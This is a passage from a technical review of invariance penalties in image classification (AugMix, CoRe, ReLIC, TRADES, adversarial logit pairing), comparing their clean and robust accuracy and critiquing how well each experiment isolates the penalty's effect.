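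An unpenalised network can also trade clean accuracy for robustness if the original images are dropped from its task loss. On CIFAR-10, dropping them lowered clean accuracy by 1.68 points and raised worst-case accuracy by 3.03. Then adding the KL penalty lowered clean accuracy by another 1.35 points and raised worst-case accuracy by another 6.30. The penalty gained more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost, so it did more than extend the existing trade-off.

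Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised networks. This bias probably doesn't explain gains this large, because the standard errors are mostly below 0.5 points and the penalised networks did better over a wide range of $\lambda$. The selection method matters more for the clean results, because clean accuracy fell as $\lambda$ grew and wasn't considered in the choice. A smaller $\lambda$ might have kept more clean accuracy with only a small loss of robustness.

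Measured robustness also depends on the test. When Yang and colleagues refined the grid to 7,500 versions per picture, accuracy on this test fell from 68.14% to 65.69% for the CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty and from 75.89% to 74.58% for the one trained with it, so the gap widened slightly. A gradient-based search would have overstated robustness, since one unpenalised network scored 88.84% against such a search but 64.26% against the grid.

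The difference between the datasets roughly fits the conditions of the no-trade-off theorem. House numbers already appear at many angles, and tilting a digit by 30° doesn't turn it into another digit. CIFAR-10 has less natural variation in orientation, so many of the rotated copies are unlike anything in the clean test set, and the theorem doesn't cover them. In principle, invariance on such copies need not reduce clean accuracy, so the observed drop must come from limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training or orientation cues that help to identify the object. Limited capacity would explain the larger drop on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, but Yang and colleagues did not test this by varying the size of the network.

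A network with 90° rotations built into its architecture, trained with random rotations, reached 93.08% clean and 71.64% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network trained with random copies and the KL penalty was slightly more robust, at 73.22%, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Some of that difference may be due to the specialised network's depth of 44 layers.

### Alterations missing from the training set

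In those experiments the test rotations came from the same range as the training rotations. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a harder test. For rotation, the networks trained on upright images and images turned by 60°, and the test added rotations of 15°, 30° and 45°. For contrast, they trained on originals and negatives, and the test added darkened versions of both. A third group of alterations removed fine texture. A network failed on a picture if it misclassified any version of that picture.

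The table compares plain augmentation with a squared-distance penalty on the logits, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Alteration | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Worst-case, no penalty | Worst-case, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 86.3% | 82.0% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Rotation | 81.1% | 78.1% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 85.2% | 86.9% | 77.7% | 83.4% |

For texture, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by more than it raised worst-case accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy for contrast is unreliable because the reported spreads are 4.5 points without the penalty and 2.0 points with it.

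The gain for rotation is only 2.1 points, compared with 14.9 for random copies in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The networks and the range of angles differ, but a simpler explanation may be the choice of training copies. This penalty compares an upright picture with one turned by 60°, so it is zero whenever the network gives the same answer for those two, even if its answer at 30° is different.

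Wang and colleagues also tried five other penalties, and their ranking disagrees with that of Yang and colleagues, who found that the KL divergence generally did slightly better than the squared distance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, KL gave lower worst-case accuracy than no penalty for texture (75.6%) and rotation (46.6%). On handwritten digits with altered texture, its mean clean accuracy was 68.7% with a spread of 41 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. The rankings may differ because Yang and colleagues used KL on the class probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues computed their penalties on logits and report that penalties on the class probabilities did substantially worse.

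Wang and colleagues also measured invariance separately from accuracy. They made $t$ versions of every picture in a class. For each version, they found the $t$ versions with the nearest outputs and calculated the percentage that came from the same picture. A perfectly invariant network that gives different pictures different outputs scores 100%. The lowest possible score is $1/t$, because each version counts as its own nearest neighbour.

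With the squared-distance penalty, this score rose from 94.1% to 100% for texture and from 67.5% to 71.3% for contrast, but only from 54.6% to 55.2% for rotation. A penalty can also raise accuracy while lowering invariance. One of the penalties used a discriminator, a small extra network trained to distinguish the outputs for originals from the outputs for altered copies. On digits with altered contrast, it raised worst-case accuracy from 95.4% to 97.7%, but the invariance score fell from 37.5% to 20.0%, close to the minimum. A discriminator compares two collections of outputs, which can look alike even if individual pictures and their altered copies produce different outputs. Veitch and colleagues' conditions on the distribution of predictions have the same limitation.

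### Corrupted images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tested a penalty on corruptions the network had never seen. The method passes a picture through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation, blends the results with random weights, and then blends the outcome with the original. The blending gives varied copies without distorting the picture as badly as one long chain would. The method leaves out operations that resemble the test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness.

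Their penalty compares the predictions for the original and two copies. If these are $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $M$ is their mean, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big).$$

Suppose the network gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both copies. The mean is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.054. With three predictions, the penalty never exceeds $\ln 3$, about 1.10, whereas the KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit. A single badly distorted copy therefore cannot dominate the loss.

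The ablation below gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with a 40-layer network.

| Training copies | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty | CIFAR-100, no penalty | CIFAR-100, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 73.1% | – | 46.7% | – |
| Random operations | 83.0% | 85.3% | 56.4% | 59.2% |
| Blended chains | 86.9% | 88.8% | 60.2% | 64.1% |

The penalty improved results in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but most of the full method's gain came from the blended copies. On CIFAR-10, the full method beat crops and flips by 15.7 points, 13.8 of which came from the copies alone.

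Even the smaller share may not be entirely due to the penalty. The task loss uses only the original picture when the penalty is applied, but without the penalty it has to use altered pictures for them to affect training. The penalised network also processes three versions of each picture at every step. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the penalty worked less well with a single copy, but they don't report a run with several copies and no penalty.

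The ablation also leaves out clean accuracy. Across four architectures, the full method averaged 94.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for standard training, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the copies.

### Gains on ordinary test images

Botev and colleagues isolated the penalty more carefully, but they tested only on ordinary images. They trained with several copies of each picture per step, and they searched for the best learning rate and training length separately for each number of copies. The penalty is the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of the $K$ copies,

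$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k\neq k'}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_{k'}).$$

Plain augmentation computes a label loss for each copy of a picture and averages the losses. The task loss can also be computed by averaging the copies' predicted probabilities, or their logits, and taking a single loss from the average. The networks below were trained on random crops and flips, with 16 copies per picture on CIFAR-100 and 8 on ImageNet.

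| What the task loss averages | CIFAR-100, no penalty | CIFAR-100, penalty | ImageNet, no penalty | ImageNet, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Probabilities | 72.5% | 75.8% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| Logits | 64.3% | 75.9% | 69.6% | 80.4% |

Training with a single copy of each picture gave 74.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 78.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the extra copies and the penalty therefore added 0.9 points each. The CIFAR-100 results are averages of five runs. Each ImageNet result comes from one run, but the penalty also improved two other ImageNet networks by 0.3 and 0.6 points when the task loss averaged the losses.

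The poor results for averaged probabilities and logits seem odd at first, because averaging over all alterations gives a prediction that is invariant by construction. The trouble is that the network itself need not be invariant. Botev and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the label depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin and the alterations are rotations. The model's logit is

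$$w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2-1.5,$$

and the correct weights are $w_1=w_2=0.4$. The average of $x_1^2$ around a circle is $r^2/2$, and so is the average of $x_2^2$, so the averaged logit depends only on $w_1+w_2$. Weights of 0.8 and 0 therefore have the same loss as the correct weights.

On the circle with $r=2$, the correct model gives every point a probability of 0.525. The model with weights 0.8 and 0 gives probabilities from 0.18 to 0.85, depending on the angle. Training does not favour the correct model if the loss averages logits, but when each rotated point has its own label loss, only the correct weights minimise the total loss.

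The KL penalty restores the missing requirement by comparing the individual predictions. With it, all three ways of averaging reached nearly the same accuracy and invariance. Botev and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy improves because the individual predictions are invariant. The experiment supports this interpretation, but the penalty could also improve accuracy in other ways, such as by discouraging overconfident predictions.

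Averaging can still help at test time. When predictions were averaged over 8 altered copies of each ImageNet test image, accuracy rose to 80.8% without the penalty and reached 80.6% with it. The penalty therefore no longer gave an advantage when training used averaged losses. On CIFAR-100, with 16 copies, the penalty still gave an advantage of 0.4 points. So on ImageNet, a user who can run the network eight times per image gets much of the same benefit without changing the training.

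On CIFAR-100, the gain from the penalty stayed about the same when Botev and colleagues made the network up to four times as wide or nearly twice as deep. This doesn't settle whether capacity explains the loss of clean accuracy that comes with invariance to rotation, since invariance to small crops and flips requires much less of a network.

### Associations that reverse

None of the experiments described so far trained on data in which style predicted the label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built such data to test CoRe, the penalty on differences within groups of images that share a label and an identity. Each experiment compared two networks with the same architecture, training images and training procedure, only one of which had the penalty. One test set had the same association between style and label as the training data, and a second reversed it.

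In one experiment, networks had to recognise whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. The training photographs with glasses were more strongly compressed, though the difference was barely visible. The ordinary network reached 98% accuracy on a test set with the same compression pattern and 35%, worse than guessing, on one with the pattern reversed. With CoRe, which grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses, accuracy was 87% and 72% respectively. The penalty therefore lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and raised accuracy on the reversed set by 37 points.

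Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then formed the groups from copies of a single photograph at different compression levels. Adding these 5,000 copies to the training set hardly changed the ordinary network, but with the penalty, accuracy on the reversed set rose to 87%. The copies all showed people with glasses and had the same low quality as before, so low quality still predicted glasses. The penalty worked anyway because it increases the training loss when a network's prediction changes with the compression level. Copies that varied the quality of every photograph, whether or not the person wore glasses, would have weakened the association between quality and glasses and made plain augmentation more competitive with the penalty, as Wang and Veitch's theorem suggests.

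The clean cost varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task and misleading style | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, CoRe | Reversed, no penalty | Reversed, CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, compression | 98% | 87% | 35% | 72% |
| Man or woman, glasses | 98.0% | 94.2% | 61.5% | 75.9% |
| The same, with pretrained features | 94.5% | 94.2% | 69.7% | 78.3% |
| Adult or child, movement | 97% | 96% | 59% | 91% |
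| Horse or elephant, colour | 76% | 70% | 48% | 70% |

The penalty reduced clean accuracy least where the content was easy to recognize without the style. The adult-or-child task used drawings of stick figures, in which height was a reliable clue. Fifty pairs among 20,000 drawings were enough to make the network largely ignore movement, although with 20 pairs the results varied widely between runs. In the man-or-woman task, using features from a large pretrained network cut the loss of clean accuracy from 3.9 points to 0.3. The horse-or-elephant network with CoRe was stable but not very accurate, reaching 70% on both test sets.

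The grouped images also have to come from both classes. In the man-or-woman task, 500 of the 16,982 training photographs were grouped, and half of those 500 showed men. When all the grouped photographs showed men, CoRe's accuracy fell to 89.9% on the familiar set and 64.3% on the reversed one.

The penalty can also help when the test data have not shifted. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained glasses detectors on about 290 photographs of only ten people, so accidental details such as a dark background could easily predict glasses. In five such training sets, CoRe raised accuracy on new people by 2.2 to 6.8 points. This fits the proofs that invariance reduces the amount of data needed. However, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen chose the penalty weight on a validation set of 2,766 photographs, over nine times the size of each training set, and someone with only 290 labelled photographs couldn't tune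 it that well.

In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, they added between 100 and 5,000 rotated copies. CoRe had a lower error on rotated digits than plain augmentation, regardless of the number of copies. With only 1,000 original digits, CoRe also had a lower error on upright digits.

### What the comparisons isolate

Comparing runs that differ only in the penalty can show that it has an effect, but not why. According to the causal account, the penalty works because it matches images with the same content and different style, but a general pressure towards similar predictions might produce some of the same gains.

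Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested whether CoRe's gains depend on matching content by changing what the penalty matched. In the glasses experiments, they grouped photographs of different people who shared a label, and most of CoRe's advantage disappeared. In the man-or-woman task, they penalised the variance of predictions across all images or within each class, and neither version improved accuracy on the reversed set. Matching content therefore matters when a misleading association reverses. The ablations by Botev and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues lack this control, so their smaller gains could partly come from general regularisation.

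A single value of $\lambda$ also gives one point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Researchers who choose $\lambda$ for robustness will tend to report a larger drop in clean accuracy than researchers who choose it for clean accuracy. If they include $\lambda=0$ among the values they try, the network they select can't score worse than the unpenalised one on the measure they used to choose $\lambda$.

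Despite these differences, clean accuracy improved more reliably when there was little labelled data or when the alterations resembled ordinary variation, such as crops and tilted house numbers. It fell most where style helped to predict the label on the clean test set. The table gives the changes from adding the penalty, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Robustness test | Clean change | Robust change |
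|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, random copies | Worst of 775 rotations and shifts | −0.5 | +14.9 |
| The same, worst of ten | Same | −1.4 | +6.3 |
| The same, original and worst copy in the task loss | Same | −2.3 | +7.8 |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | Same | −4.5 | +13.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, SVHN, random copies | Same | +2.3 | +8.3 |
| The same, original and worst copy in the task loss | Same | −0.2 | +3.3 |
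| Wang and colleagues, texture | Worst of 5 versions | −4.3 | +2.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, rotation | Worst of 5 versions | −3.0 | +2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, contrast | Worst of 6 versions | +1.7 | +5.7 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10, blended copies | Average over 15 corruptions | Not reported | +1.9 |
| Botev and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | None | +0.9 | – |
| Botev and colleagues, ImageNet | None | +0.8 | – |
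| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, glasses, ten people | None | +2.2 to +6.8 | – |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, glasses, compression | Reversed association | −11 | +37 |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, man or woman | Reversed association | −3.9 | +14.5 |

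## Pretraining without labels

Mitrovic and colleagues tested ReLIC by using it to train a network on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They then froze the network and used the labels to train a linear classifier on its features. This test, called a linear probe, measures how well a simple classifier can predict the class from those features.

They compared ReLIC with two earlier methods. SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), uses a contrastive loss and no separate penalty. BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), never compares a photograph with other photographs. All the networks below are ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer design.

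| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with BYOL's target network | 74.8% | 70.8 | 76.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 76.7 | 63.9% |

ReLIC beat the corresponding baseline on every measure. Its gains in clean accuracy were small, and the only large difference was in corruption error, which was 11 points lower for ReLIC than for SimCLR.

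### Why the gain over BYOL is small

BYOL trains an online network to predict, from one altered copy of a photograph, the features that a second network computes from another copy. If $q$ is the prediction and $z'$ is the second network's output, the loss is

$$\left\|\frac{q}{\|q\|}-\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|^2 = 2-2\cos(q,z').$$

BYOL's loss is zero only when the two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2. Its whole objective is therefore a kind of invariance penalty. Mitrovic and colleagues note that it resembles the squared-distance version of their penalty.

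A network with constant features would also have zero loss, and BYOL has no contrastive term to rule that out. To avoid it, BYOL uses gradient descent to update only the online network. The weights of the second network, called the target network, follow the online weights as a slow moving average, at first covering 0.4% of the remaining distance at each step. Grill and colleagues never saw a collapse to constant features in their experiments. They suspect that the moving average and the extra prediction step make that solution unstable, but they have no proof.

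Switching from BYOL to ReLIC thus replaces one invariance term with another and adds a contrastive loss. Because both methods encourage invariance, the half-point gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence of the value of invariance itself.

SimCLR is a better stand-in for training without the penalty, but its contrastive loss also draws copies of a photograph together. ReLIC's KL term adds the requirement that the photograph's similarities to other photographs stay the same across copies.

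### Corruption error

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a network's mistakes with those of AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, so ReLIC's score of 63.6 on that corruption means an error rate of 56.3%, and BYOL's 65.9 means 58.4%.

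ReLIC had a lower error than SimCLR on all 15 corruptions. With the target network, it had a lower error than BYOL on 13. (Mitrovic and colleagues claim 14, but in their figures BYOL has the lower error on both glass blur and pixelation.) Almost half of the total advantage over BYOL comes from the three kinds of noise. Better clean accuracy doesn't account for all of it, since ReLIC also did slightly better on a version of the score that first subtracts each network's clean error (88.4 against 90.0 for BYOL, where lower is better).

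ReLIC's lead over supervised training is less informative about the penalty, because ReLIC's alterations include blur and changes in contrast and brightness, all of which ImageNet-C tests. Even SimCLR, which has no penalty, has a lower error score than the supervised network on the contrast corruption (54 against 71), although it does far worse on average. The alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage on contrast.

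Supervised networks can also do much better than this baseline. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports an mCE of 53.6 for a supervised ResNet-50 trained on more varied alterations, with clean accuracy 0.3 points lower. This 23-point improvement is about four times ReLIC's lead over the ordinary supervised network.

### Drawings and other renditions

Most of the supervised network's apparent lead on ImageNet-R may come from the scoring. Its error is 63.9%, against 76.2% for the best ReLIC model. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a network makes fewer mistakes when it chooses among 200 answers. The 63.9% matches the figure that Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced the test. They also reported an error of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, whereas the usual error over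 all 1,000 is about 24%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explicitly restricts predictions on ImageNet-R to the 200 classes. If the ReLIC models had to choose among all 1,000, that alone would raise their errors.

A later retest fits this explanation. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) reports the same error for ReLIC as before, but 76.0% error for the supervised network. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) likewise reports only about 21% accuracy, or 79% error, for a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R. ReLIC is therefore probably level with supervised training here rather than 12 points behind, though it still shows no advantage on drawings and sculptures.

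### Do the comparisons isolate the penalty?

The obvious experiment is to train ReLIC again with $\alpha=0$ and change nothing else, but Mitrovic and colleagues report no such run in the main text or appendices. They also don't repeat any ImageNet run with different random seeds, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

ReLIC differs from SimCLR in at least two other ways. Both methods compute their losses on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which they discard after training. SimCLR's head has two layers, according to *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024). ReLIC's has four hidden layers, which Mitrovic and colleagues chose by searching over depths and widths. ReLIC's alterations include solarisation, which is not among the three that the SimCLR paper lists.

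Either difference could plausibly produce a one-point gain in clean accuracy. The large gap in corruption error is harder to explain that way. However, Mitrovic and colleagues tuned the linear classifier on four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and they don't make clear whether SimCLR's classifier was tuned the same way.

Clean accuracy depends more on other design choices than on the penalty. Adding BYOL's target network and settings raised ReLIC's accuracy from 70.3% to 74.8%. SwAV, which assigns altered copies of an image to clusters and has no explicit penalty, reached 70.1% with SimCLR's alterations, just below ReLIC's 70.3%, and 75.3% with stronger alterations.

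An experiment by Tomasev and colleagues gives a rough idea of the noise. They varied the number of other photographs in the contrastive comparison from 1 to 4,096, and accuracy ranged from 75.1% to 75.5% with no clear trend. ReLIC's lead over BYOL is only slightly larger than that range, though they say results vary less when training lasts longer than the 300 passes through the data used in this test. The same experiment makes the KL term's dependence on the batch less of a concern, since the number of photographs compared hardly affected accuracy.

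Mitrovic and colleagues also measured how well the representation separates classes. For two classes $k$ and $k'$ with mean features $\mu_k$ and $\mu_{k'}$, they define

$$F=\frac{\|\mu_k-\mu_{k'}\|^2}{\sum_{i,j\in C_k}\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2},$$

where $C_k$ is the set of images in class $k$. A higher ratio means that classes are farther apart or more compact. ReLIC's median ratio was 162 higher than SimCLR's, while a third method, AMDIM, stayed close to 20.

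The printed formula can't produce these numbers. With 50 images per class, a ratio of 20 would mean that the distance between class means is over 300 times the distance from a typical image to its own class mean, so a linear classifier would make almost no mistakes. The plotted values presumably include some unstated scaling. The ordering supports the idea that ReLIC's classes are more compact, but this comparison has the same confounds as the others.

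### Atari games

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment by Mitrovic and colleagues, who trained game-playing systems on 57 Atari games. Each system had a second encoder that learned only from a self-supervised loss. They made the altered copies by slightly shifting each frame and brightening or darkening it. ReLIC and SimCLR both ran without a projection head and had the same listed settings, including the optimiser, learning rate and temperature.

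ReLIC exceeded average human performance in 51 games and SimCLR in 49. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 100, ReLIC's median score was 833 and SimCLR's was 593. ReLIC scored higher than SimCLR in 39 games, lower in 11 and the same in seven. That split is more one-sided than chance would usually produce, though many of the differences are tiny.

Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that the penalty itself helps, but it measures performance on the games used for training, not robustness. CURL, a contrastive method for game-playing and control, also came close, with 49 games above human level and a median of 820. Feeding altered frames directly to the system, which is closer to plain augmentation, gave only 34 games above human level, but in that version the game's training signal could also change both encoders, so the penalty wasn't the only difference.

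### ReLICv2

Tomasev and colleagues kept ReLIC's two losses but changed the copies of each photograph that the losses compare. ReLICv2 uses four large copies and two small crops, where ReLIC used two large copies. Unlike ReLIC, it also replaces the background of a large copy with a random shade of grey 10% of the time. A separate network, trained without labels, estimates where the background is.

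ReLICv2 reached 77.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 2.3 points more than ReLIC and 0.6 more than the supervised baseline in the same comparison. Both versions have the penalty, so the improvement over ReLIC comes from the new copies of each image. Going from two large copies to four added 0.7 points, and two small crops added another 1.3. With two large copies, removing backgrounds added 0.5 points.

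In shorter training runs, removing the background from 10% of the large copies raised accuracy from 75.2% to 75.4%, but removing it from all of them lowered accuracy to 73.7%. BYOL also gained 0.3 points from the 10% setting, so the benefit doesn't depend on ReLIC's penalty.

Tomasev and colleagues tested whether invariance matters by adding the same copies and background removal to SimCLR and training each method for 100 passes through the data.

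| Method | Original | With the added copies and background removal |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ReLIC | 61.1% | 67.5% |

The ReLICv2 paper concludes that invariance plays a crucial role, because the additions raised ReLIC's accuracy by 6.4 points and SimCLR's by only 1.7. But much of ReLIC's larger gain comes from its lower starting point, and with the additions it leads SimCLR by 1.3 points. ReLICv2 also has a target network, and changing how that network updates can change accuracy by more than 1.3 points. In a separate test, accuracy was 75.5% with a suitable moving average and 73.5% when the target copied the online network. The table therefore shows that ReLIC as a whole makes good use of varied copies, but it doesn't show how much the KL term contributes.

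ReLICv2 was only slightly more robust than ReLIC, despite its higher clean accuracy. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 44.8%, compared with 44.5% for ReLIC, 42.8% for BYOL and 31.1% for SimCLR. It did worse than ReLIC on six of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise. On ImageNet-R, accuracy was 23.9% for ReLICv2 and 23.8% for ReLIC.

The ObjectNet dataset should be a better test of background removal because it shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. ReLICv2 scored 25.9% on it and ReLIC 23.8%. However, the published table gives each of ReLIC and BYOL the same score on ObjectNet as on ImageNet-R, so the older methods' ObjectNet scores may be a copying error.

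The training photographs had a much larger effect. When Tomasev and colleagues pretrained ReLICv2 on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to about 33% despite the penalty. Clean accuracy also fell, to 71.4% even after the longest training. They suggest that the robustness tests, which were built from or around ImageNet, are less similar to JFT-300M than to ImageNet.

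The comparison also depends on the choice of supervised baseline. Tomasev and colleagues report 40.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C for theirs, but *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports 46.1% for another supervised ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy. If the two averages are comparable, the second network is more robust than ReLICv2. That paper also reports 78.7% on ImageNet-C and 69.9% on ImageNet-R for ViT-H/14, a much larger network of a different design.

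### A similar penalty in distillation

Researchers outside DeepMind, where Mitrovic and most of her colleagues worked, have tried a similar penalty in distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a larger trained "teacher". *Distilling Invariant Representations with Dual Augmentation* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) compares two distillation methods on CIFAR-100. Contrastive representation distillation trains the student's features for an image to match the teacher's features for the same image. Invariant causal distillation combines a contrastive loss with a KL penalty modelled on ReLIC's.

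The method with the penalty had lower clean accuracy in six of seven teacher–student pairs, by up to 1.3 points. When both methods also trained the student on the teacher's class probabilities, the one with the penalty was more accurate in four of the seven, and every difference was below half a point. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki also tried giving the teacher and student differently altered copies. Without the teacher's class probabilities, that version was less accurate than the purely contrastive method in all seven pairs. They describe their results as preliminary and have discontinued the project. The methods may differ in other ways, but the results show no consistent gain in clean accuracy from adding the penalty to a contrastive loss.

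## Tests against deliberately chosen perturbations

In the standard test of adversarial robustness, the attacker may change every colour value in an image by a small amount, for example at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Random copies prepare a network poorly for this test. For example, a linear classifier might scale the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture to between 0 and 1, multiply each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. If every value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by 0.017. If every value moves by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.96, about 55 times as much. A penalty averaged over random copies would barely reflect this weakness.

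Attacks also differ from style changes in their causes. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, write the attacked image as $\tilde X = X+E$, where the perturbation $E$ depends on the image $X$, its label $Y$ and the network's parameters $\theta$. In their graph, an attack is an intervention on $E$ that leaves the style $S$ almost unchanged, because such small perturbations can't alter lighting or texture much. An augmentation, by contrast, is chosen without regard to the label or the network. The two kinds of change share only the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

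### Penalising the worst pixel change

Adversarial training is the equivalent of plain augmentation. At each step it searches for a harmful version of each image and trains the network on that version with the original label. TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty instead. It starts from a decomposition of the error under attack,

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

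where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the error on clean images and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. The task loss deals with $R_{\text{nat}}$ and the penalty with $R_{\text{bdy}}$:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

This is the worst-case invariance penalty, with small pixel changes in place of rotations. Its weight is $1/\lambda$, so here a smaller $\lambda$ means a heavier penalty. Since $D$ doesn't involve the label, the penalty can also be applied to unlabelled images.

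*SORA* (2026) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describe $D$ as a KL divergence, but with the two predictions in opposite orders. For their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues specify cross-entropy, as in stability training. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of one of the predictions.

The theory of Zhang and colleagues covers a slightly different penalty. For two classes, it bounds the error under attack using a term $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$, where the sign of the score $f$ gives the class. With $\phi(a)=\max(1-a,0)$ and $\lambda=1$, two scores of 0.5 agree exactly but incur a penalty of 0.75, while scores of 2 and 3 incur none. The term therefore favors confident scores on the same side of the boundary, whereas a KL penalty favors only agreement. Zhang and colleagues call their extension to many classes a heuristic, and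 the bound doesn't apply to it.

They measured the effect of the weight with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, the gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 4 to 5 gains only a third of a point. On handwritten digits, where the classes are easier to tell apart, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

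A larger network allows a comparison with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | Not reported |
| Stability training (random noise) | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Stability training gave almost no protection against deliberately chosen perturbations because it uses randomly altered copies. TRADES with a weight of 1 beat adversarial training on both robustness and clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still 6.7 points lower than that of ordinary training, and a weight of 6 widened the gap to 10.4 points.

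The comparison with adversarial training doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. TRADES computes the task loss on clean images, while adversarial training computes it on attacked ones, so some of the difference in clean accuracy may come from the task loss.

### Adversarial logit pairing and the limits of testing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, seemed to make a cleaner comparison. They trained both networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and for one they added a penalty on the squared distance between the logits for each clean image and its attacked version. The penalty raised accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 96.4% on handwritten digits and from 44.4% to 46.9% on house numbers. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the digits and fell by 0.7 points on the house numbers.

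The improvement was far larger on ImageNet, from 3.9% to 27.9%. The attacker in this test could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255 and had to make the network give one particular wrong answer.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released ImageNet model under the same limits and found an accuracy of 0.6%. The attacker obtained the chosen wrong answer on 98.6% of images. When any wrong answer counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The retest shows that the released version of the defence failed, but it doesn't directly measure the network behind the 27.9%.

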